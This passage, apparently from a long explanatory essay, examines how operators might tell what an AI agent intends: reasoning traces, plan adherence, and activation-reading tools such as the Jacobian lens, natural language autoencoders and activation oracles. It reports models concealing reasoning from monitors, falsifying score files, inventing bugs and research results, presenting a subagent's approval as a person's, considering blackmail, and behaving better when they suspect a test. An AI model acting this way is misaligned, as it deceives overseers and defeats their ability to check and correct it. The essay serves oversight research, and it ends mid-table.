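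These experiments used harmless tasks and models much smaller than the leading agents, so the percentages may not carry over. The researchers also had to assume that a fact with a measurable effect was important enough for a good trace to mention. Their method finds omissions only across many traces, so an operator who has stopped one agent can't use it to show that the agent's trace left something out.

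### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Even an honest account of what an agent intends may be a poor predictor of what it does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models choose a type of plan, write it out and then act with it in view. The harness did not force them to follow the plan. A rule-based checker counted a run as following its plan only if the agent carried out every step the checker could score, in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

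The table gives the share of runs that kept to the plan, as a range across the three models:

| Test | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: simulated household tasks | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web: tasks on websites | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |

Agents did better on a fourth test, another set of web tasks called WebArena, but the paper's text and table give different figures for it. The rates for long plans are also uncertain, because some are based on few runs.

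The checker is fairly crude. Oota and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 ALFWorld runs with those of two people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, it scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. The two people scored only 0.35 with each other, so even humans found it hard to tell whether an agent had followed its plan. The checker would also count sensibly skipping an unnecessary step as a departure from the plan. The exact rates are therefore not very reliable, but the drop from short plans to longer ones in the household tasks is large enough that it is probably real.

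This affects how an operator should read the list of pending steps that some harnesses display. Payments 4 and 5 are on the invoice agent's plan, and an operator could reasonably guess that the agent will make them. A twelve-step plan for closing the month's books would be much weaker evidence of what the agent will do at step nine. The trace and the log could show whether the agent has already begun to depart from the plan.

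A harness can make a plan more reliable by handing the agent one step at a time. With harnesses that enforced the type of plan, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4, one of the three models, rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. Some of the household gain probably came from extra attempts, since the best harness for those tasks tried several plans and picked the most promising result. Even when the harness held agents to a fixed list on the household tasks, they finished the whole list within the step limit in only 54% to 73% of cases.

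A trace can also show an agent considering a rule that it then breaks. The system card includes results from simulated cybersecurity exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Astra. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt Astra to go beyond its task, it discussed the task's limits in its trace every time, but often went on to exceed them. An operator who stopped such a run during that discussion could easily have been reassured by it. The invoice agent's list of reasons for and against deletion could be misread in the same way.

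### GPT-6 Astra and the developers' reply

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra misbehaves in tests, its trace is less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", so access to the actions did not make up for what was missing from the trace. OpenAI's tests also indicate that a model like Astra can sometimes hide its reasoning from a monitor, mostly when researchers instruct it to.

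The system card also reports that Astra can do far more with written reasoning switched off than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. Even so, a model that can do more without writing needs a trace for fewer tasks, so an operator has to rely more on its habit of writing one. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a hard task requires it to write, so the argument from working memory may still hold for the most demanding tasks.

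Astra can also control its trace much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told what its reasoning should or shouldn't contain, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, described the lack of such control as reassuring. But better control doesn't always go with worse monitorability. Across 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship varied with the instruction and the test.

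The cause of the change is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can run the same layers several times before writing a token. This lets a model do more computation between tokens, and Korbak and colleagues had warned about designs of this kind. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain the increase in control, which happened during training. A new design does not always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model of a different type was about as monitorable as the Gemma model it was compared with, despite writing shorter traces.

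OpenAI replies that monitoring is one of several layers of protection. It relies mainly on training models to behave well, and uses monitoring to see what they do and to catch some of what training misses. It also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that continued 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for behaviour that a user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could reflect Astra's lower monitorability, because a monitor also raises fewer flags when a model leaves fewer signs. But actions this severe often show up in the log whatever the trace contains, so better behaviour probably accounts for much of the drop.

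A critic in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* thinks that within a year reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do their current job. OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour if the decline continues in future models.

The reply about layers is a good reason to keep monitoring, since a monitor that catches most bad runs prevents harm even if it misses some. It is less useful to an operator who wants to know what one particular agent was about to do. If the invoice agent's trace contains a decision to delete the records, that is important evidence and the operator should act on it. But the model may have decided to delete them without writing that down, so the operator can't rule it out just because the decision isn't in the trace. OpenAI is looking into alternatives to reading the trace, including methods that monitor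 a model's activations.

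## The case for reading activations: tools that list the concepts a model is using

If the invoice agent has decided to delete the supplier records but hasn't written that down, the place to look is its activations. People who favour this approach hope that developers will one day be able to scan a model for problems. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined a "brain scan" that would have a good chance of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive.

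Amodei was writing about check-ups of a whole model, while an operator who has stopped an agent wants to know about one run. The same tools can do both, but only for an operator with access to the activations. That operator can also rebuild a close copy of the activations from the stored text and take readings later, at any token in the run.

### Earlier tools

A probe is a small model trained to predict one chosen fact from activations. To build one for deletion, researchers would collect activations from many runs in which the agent was about to delete something and many in which it wasn't. The simplest method averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first, which gives a direction. The further a new activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a deletion. Probes need little computing power, but researchers have to choose the fact in advance,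 so a probe for deletion would not reveal an unexpected motive for the letters to suppliers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare several of these tools in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and add that a probe may pick up information the model encodes but doesn't use.

The logit lens needs no examples. It takes the fixed matrix that turns the last layer's residual stream into token scores, applies it to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but earlier layers encode things differently. On a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars before answering "red", the logit lens listed both words in the later layers, but "vah", "valea" and "general" in earlier ones.

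Engineers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild activations by adding together a few entries from a list of perhaps a million directions, called features. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so they can include things nobody thought to look for. However, the training is expensive, and a person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a feature that responds to numerical limits and ranges, and another that responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

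Attribution graphs build on such features. For a single prompt, researchers trace which features in earlier layers contributed to features in later layers and to the output, and draw the result as a circuit diagram. The diagram can help explain why a model produced a given token, but it is less useful to an operator who wants a general list of active concepts before the agent acts.

### How the Jacobian lens works

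Gurnee and colleagues published a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. Like the logit lens, it translates activations into words, but it first accounts for how the remaining layers would change the activations.

Imagine changing one number in the residual stream very slightly, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position. Through attention, it also alters the final vectors at later positions. A Jacobian is a table of these effects: for each number in the earlier vector, it gives the rate at which each number in the final vector would change. The Jacobian lens uses an average of many such tables:

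$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same position or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The researchers averaged over positions in one thousand 128-token prompts, sampled from text like that used to train models, to get one matrix per layer.

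The averaging matters because a table from a single prompt would mix what the model could say about a concept with what that prompt makes it say. If the prompt demands a yes-or-no answer, for example, a representation of deleting might mainly raise the score of "yes". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts should largely cancel out such effects and leave the general link between the representation and the word "delete".

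To read an activation, the researchers compute

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big).$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ estimates the activation's average effect on the final vector. The norm step rescales the result to a standard size, the fixed matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by these numbers produces a ranked list.

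A toy case shows what the correction does. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the final matrix scored "delete" by the first number and "pay" by the second. Suppose also that a middle layer stores the concept of deleting in the second number, and that later layers move it to the first. At that middle layer, the activation (0, 3) represents deleting, but the logit lens would put "pay" at the top. The Jacobian lens includes the move:

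$$J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Leaving out the rescaling, "delete" now scores 3 and "pay" scores 0. Softmax turns these into $e^3/(e^3+e^0) \approx 0.95$ and 0.05.

A developer has to compute the Jacobian lens's matrices only once per model. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual final step, so applying the lens to large numbers of transcripts would be practical. Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the Jacobian lens and the logit lens identified known unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens did better, even when its matrices were averaged over only ten prompts.

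### What a list of words means

Each list describes the activation at one layer and one token position. It ranks the words that this activation would make the model more likely to write, immediately or later, on average across many contexts. If "delete" is near the top, the concept is probably active in a form that the model could put into words, although it may never write the word.

The lists' usefulness varies with depth. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens can't read them. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the lists often name abstract concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to write.

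In one example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model's output only counts to five. The lists show that it has identified the task as counting, and they include "halfway" and "done" as it progresses, though neither word appears in the prompt or the output. The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also appear near the top, apparently in response to the request to introspect. In the final layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

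Progress markers could be useful in a long task whose log gives no clear end point, although an operator doesn't need a lens to see how far a model has counted. The markers reflect the model's own assessment, so the invoice agent might well represent payment 3 as "done" while the bank is holding the order until midnight.

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 words are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that such a small set of words can account for. It makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In it, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues caution that 25 words don't amount to 25 separate ideas, because several of them often describe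 the same thing.

Experiments with word lists support this. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animal words.

A reading taken only when the invoice agent stopped would therefore miss most of what it had been working on. If the agent was writing about invoice 4, "delete" might be absent from the current lists but prominent in the lists from a hundred tokens earlier. The model can still use that earlier representation through attention, so an operator has to apply the lens to the whole run.

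### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

The words in the list might only accompany the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares them to a scoreboard, which displays a game without affecting it. To test this, the researchers changed the activations and observed whether the output changed too.

Every word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. To swap two words, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each word's direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one test, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model normally answers "8", and "spider" appears in the tool's lists although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model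 answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that each had one unspoken step. The answer changed to fit the new step in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a separate test, swapping one country for another gave the matching answer in 42 of 48 cases, across questions about facts such as capitals and languages, but swaps between small numbers never worked at normal strength. The researchers suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match their tokens.

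To test whether other parts of the activations influence the answer just as much, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant words in the J-space fixed. This is good evidence that the model reasons with some of the concepts the lens lists.

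Neel Nanda, an invited expert who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in the external commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different company. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less convinced by some of the finer claims about how that memory is structured. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so it is less clear that the model used that step to reach those answers.

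The researchers also tried removing the ten most active words at each position, except those the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text, find facts in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When they did this across most of the middle layers, its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write down. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the argument that a reasoning trace serves as working memory, because a model that doesn't write down its intermediate steps has to hold them in its activations, where the lens can find some of them.

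Other processing does not go through the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used the passage's language in all three tasks, but continuing the passage did not require the representation that the lens reads.

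In another test, the model had to break lines at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. The lists contained no numbers until the model was asked for the character count or for something that depended on it.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space. This matters to an operator because deleting records takes one short command, of a kind that a coding agent may have issued many times in training. The lens could miss such a command for much the same reason that the reasoning trace could.

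### What the lens has found in misbehaving models

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests of Claude models. The first row of the table comes from Opus 4.5 and the others from Opus 4.6.

| What the model was doing | Where the researchers took the reading | Words they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invented search results, which claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team | Inside the search results | fake, injection, fraud, poison |
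| Editing a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | On part of a field name, as it typed the false figures | manipulation |
| Adding a made-up bug to a program after failing to find a real one | On the verb "add", before its text mentioned any deception | fake |
| Having a subagent approve its action, then presenting the approval as a person's | As it wrote the message | fake, fraud |

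In the first case, the model left the search results out of its reply and reported research progress it had made up. The words in the list suggest that it took the results for a prompt injection (text planted in an agent's input to manipulate it). Someone who read only the reply might have concluded that the model had overlooked them. If the invoice agent ignored a message from a supplier, a similar list could help an operator tell whether the agent distrusted the message or overlooked it.

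In the other three cases, the misconduct is already visible in the log, and the lens adds evidence that it was not an honest mistake. But these are individual cases that the researchers read by hand, and someone who knows what a model did can easily find a fitting word among many 25-word lists. The cases don't show how often the lens would reveal misconduct that nobody already suspected.

Tests on deliberately misaligned models are more informative because they include a comparison with an ordinary model. Other researchers had trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then on tasks where it learned to cheat. It then misbehaved in ways they had not trained directly. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers, and made its reply begin with "I". At that token, its lists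 contained words such as "secretly", "trick", "fraud" and "deliberately", while the comparison model's lists contained almost none.

These words were already common after the model had trained on the documents but before it had practised cheating, so they could partly reflect what it had learned about cheating as well as an inclination to cheat. The signal was also weaker when the researchers let the model begin its own replies and averaged over the first 20 tokens.

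A second model had a hidden goal closer to what an operator might hope to find. Its training had taught it to exploit supposed biases in the automated judges that reward models during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them in the misaligned model. The lens can evidently detect a goal unrelated to the current request, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An operator who didn't know this would have seen them among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

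The lens could also help with replays. In one test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lists contained "fake" and "fictional", so the model had probably recognised that the situation was artificial. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed a set of such words from its activations.

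An operator who replays the invoice agent with a simulated bank faces the same problem, because the agent may recognise the simulation and behave better than it would with real money. If the tool lists "simulation" or "fake" in the replays but not in the original run, the operator should treat a low count of deletions with suspicion.

### From a word to an intention

Suppose "delete" is near the top of the invoice agent's lists. The operator now knows the concept is active but still has to find out why, and there are several innocent explanations.

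A concept may be on the list only because the prompt mentioned it. In some of the experiments, mentioning a concept was enough to bring it into the J-space on most trials, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. A standing instruction never to delete records could therefore be enough to put "delete" on the list.

The agent may also be using the concept to avoid the action. The researchers showed the model sentences that hinted at something, such as France, and asked it to name something else of the same kind. When they removed the hinted concept from the earlier middle layers, the model mistakenly named it about five times as often. Removing it from those layers had little effect when the task was to name the concept. If the same holds for actions, "delete" could be active because the agent is trying not to delete anything.

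The blackmail test shows that the lists are not reliable forecasts of what a model will do. Just before the model began its reply, they contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". An operator who took those words as a plan would have been wrong in all 180 runs, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. At most, the words show that the model was considering coercion or had recognised an opportunity for it.

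In another transcript, the model corrected a tool's wrong result without saying so. "Hiding" appeared in the lists before the tool had returned that result. The researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private.

The lens also can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens, because it has one direction for each token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "blackmail" shows up as "black", which a reader could easily misunderstand. Gurnee and colleagues made an extended version with about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, and it listed "blackmail" directly. Someone still has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the extended version sometimes skips intermediate steps and lists the final answer too early. Some lists also contain words that the researchers can't interpret.

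Even a clear list doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. "Delete", "supplier" and "records" could reflect a plan to delete the supplier records, a suspicion that a supplier has deleted some records, or a decision to keep the records until the auditors have finished. The list doesn't show who would do the deleting, when it would happen or whether the agent has decided to do it. An operator could replace "delete" with another word in a restored copy of the agent and see whether its next action changes. That would test whether the concept affects the action, but not how it relates to the other concepts.

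Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses during an investigation. He thinks it will miss some important concepts and produce many false positives, and that it may not help in any given case, but he adds that basically no existing interpretability tool does better. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are hopeful that the J-space could reveal something about how models weigh their options, if it really has a privileged role in deliberation. Much of the external commentary is about how the J-space resembles human consciousness, but an operator can use the lens without settling that question.

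The researchers turned the lists for Opus 4.6 into a single score for whether the model suspected a test, then compared it with the output of a tool that describes activations in sentences. A position that the second tool flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. But that tool flagged only 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. With so few real cases to find, a monitor based on this score would probably raise mostly false alarms.

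Gurnee and colleagues also compared word lists with descriptions in sentences. They gave an automated investigator six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been representing, such as whether it suspected a test, and scored its answers out of ten. The investigator did about as well with word lists from a single layer as with sentences on four of the transcripts, but considerably worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. In the first of these two, the lists contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator could not tell whether the model thought it was being tested. The comparison somewhat favours the sentences, because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that had used the sentence-producing tool.

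## The case for reading activations: tools that describe a model's state in sentences

The word lists could not show whether "delete", "supplier" and "records" were part of a plan, a suspicion or a warning. A sentence such as "the agent intends to delete the supplier records after the last payment" would answer that question if it were true. Two kinds of tool now produce such sentences. A natural language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation, and an activation oracle answers a question about one. Both are language models, so their output is easy to read but can include fabricated claims.

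### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can't train a model to describe activations in the usual way, because nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their method has four steps:

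1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and save the activation at one layer and one token position.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The saved activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a vector.
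4. The training software compares this vector with the saved activation and adjusts both copies to bring the two closer together.

The quantity they reduce is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer (AV) writes for it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor makes from that description. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that bring $\text{AR}(z)$ closer to $\mathbf{h}$.

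This formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The summaries are another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking at that point, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

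The two copies could also have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

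$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$. If that system's error is 0.50 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

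The score measures how much of the variation in a model's activations a description captures, so the missing 20% to 40% isn't the share of the model's intentions that these tools miss. Suppose 60% of the variation in the invoice agent's activations came from the topic and format of the text, and only 1% from whether it had decided to delete the records. A description that covered only the topic and format would score 0.60, and adding the decision would raise the score to 0.61. A tool with a score of 0.70 could therefore report every such decision or none of them. Missing a decision like this is a realistic worry, since the small part of the activations that the Jacobian lens reads has a large effect on the model's answers.

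A high score doesn't show that a description is true, either, so that needs separate evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a clerk asked for "the overdue invoice from the printer in Leeds" might find the right file even if the invoice isn't overdue.

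### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and looked for other evidence to support what they found. In one case, they asked the model to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged it to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the code tool and relied on that answer. This was supported by an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

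A case from Claude Mythos Preview gives less direct support. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of the model's activations presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

The researchers ran a causal test on Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked it for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers were rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of its activations, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector.

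Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but point out that the activation could represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, rather than a belief about rewards. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so. The researchers used the tool to describe the model's state at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the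 figure was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe what the model suspected, so the researchers tried to change it. The counts rose when they pushed the activations towards a "being tested" direction and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts also tended to lower the counts. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might only represent how artificial a prompt looks, which would change in the same way. Either interpretation would give an operator reason to be cautious about trusting a replay.

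In the most demanding test, an AI investigator examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit its judges' supposed biases, like the chocolate-favouring model in the previous section. The investigator could talk to the model and use various tools, and it succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

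The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They used activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located the relevant concept. Descriptions from autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through often included particular biases but not the motive behind them. An operator reading the wrong layer of the invoice agent might likewise find "deleting records" without the reason for it.

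In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) address this by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. On Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer became better at reporting concepts that were easier to read in earlier layers, and did about as well as before or better on other tests.

### Asking an activation a question

An operator usually has a particular question, such as "What will the agent do next?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions from a model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the studied model with additional training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the second layer, the software scales one saved activation to match the size of the vector already in the residual stream, then adds it to that vector. The oracle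 then writes its answer as usual.

The oracle is trained on three kinds of examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions the model had received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Predicting the later tokens is close to predicting what the model will do next, at least over the length of a short command.

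Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. An oracle reading their activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. However, an oracle usually answers even when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty.

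Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations contain. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's answers were right only half the time. But when given one flattering and one ordinary case, it gave the flattering case the higher "yes" score, relative to "no", 83% of the time. An operator who asks whether the invoice agent is about to delete records should therefore compare this score with scores from ordinary runs rather than rely on a "no".

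The order of the options can affect the answer too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then ask again with the options reversed and average the results.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They wrote better practice questions, used text that the studied model had produced itself, took activations from five neighbouring layers and added them at greater strength. On a set of tests where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Giving an oracle activations from more positions also helped. When they asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The improved oracles still often make things up.

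### What activations add to the transcript

An oracle can give a correct answer without finding anything new. Activations contain a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and guess from it, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. If the invoice agent has just written three reasons for deleting the records, an oracle that answers "it will delete them" may only be inferring this from those reasons. The operator already has the transcript and could have made the same guess.

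One way to check an oracle is to give it activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier texts, and see whether its answers differ as they should. The improved oracles did substantially better on this test. But Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the reasoning trace.

Descriptions do sometimes add information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a book's historical period, a blogger's age group and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The advantage may be smaller with stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

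Another of their tests resembles the problem with payment 2. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model registered the result as false. If the invoice agent wrote "payment 2 complete" with no answer from the bank, a similar description could help an operator tell whether the agent had invented the result or made an honest mistake.

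The evidence is less encouraging for an operator who wants to know why an agent acted. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study, also led by Karvonen, that tested whether tools that read activations help predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. Several tools, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone. An operator can answer that kind of question more directly by replaying the invoice agent with "finish the month's books" in place of "close the accounts".

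### Concepts an oracle fails to report

Training an oracle on the agent it will inspect can make the oracle worse, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing it. They then trained oracles on activations from these versions and asked the oracles for the word.

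On the versions trained most strongly to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a version with the same secret only 35%. The differences were smaller for versions that had learned to refuse, which were harder for every oracle to read.

A simple probe could still find the secret word inside the oracle, and the oracle became more likely to name it when the researchers removed the additional training from some of its middle layers. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was seldom the right answer.

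The experiments cover one small model and five words, so they don't show how common such blind spots are. They do suggest that an oracle might fail to report a persistent goal if that goal had shaped the invoice agent's activations throughout the oracle's training. As a precaution, a developer should also try an oracle trained on the model as it was before its additional training.

### How often descriptions contain invented details

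A confabulation is a false detail that one of these tools adds to a description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulations in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked each one against the text that produced the activation. Another test measured whether a reader could use the description to pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

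| Model described | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description those claims take up | Correct choice of continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
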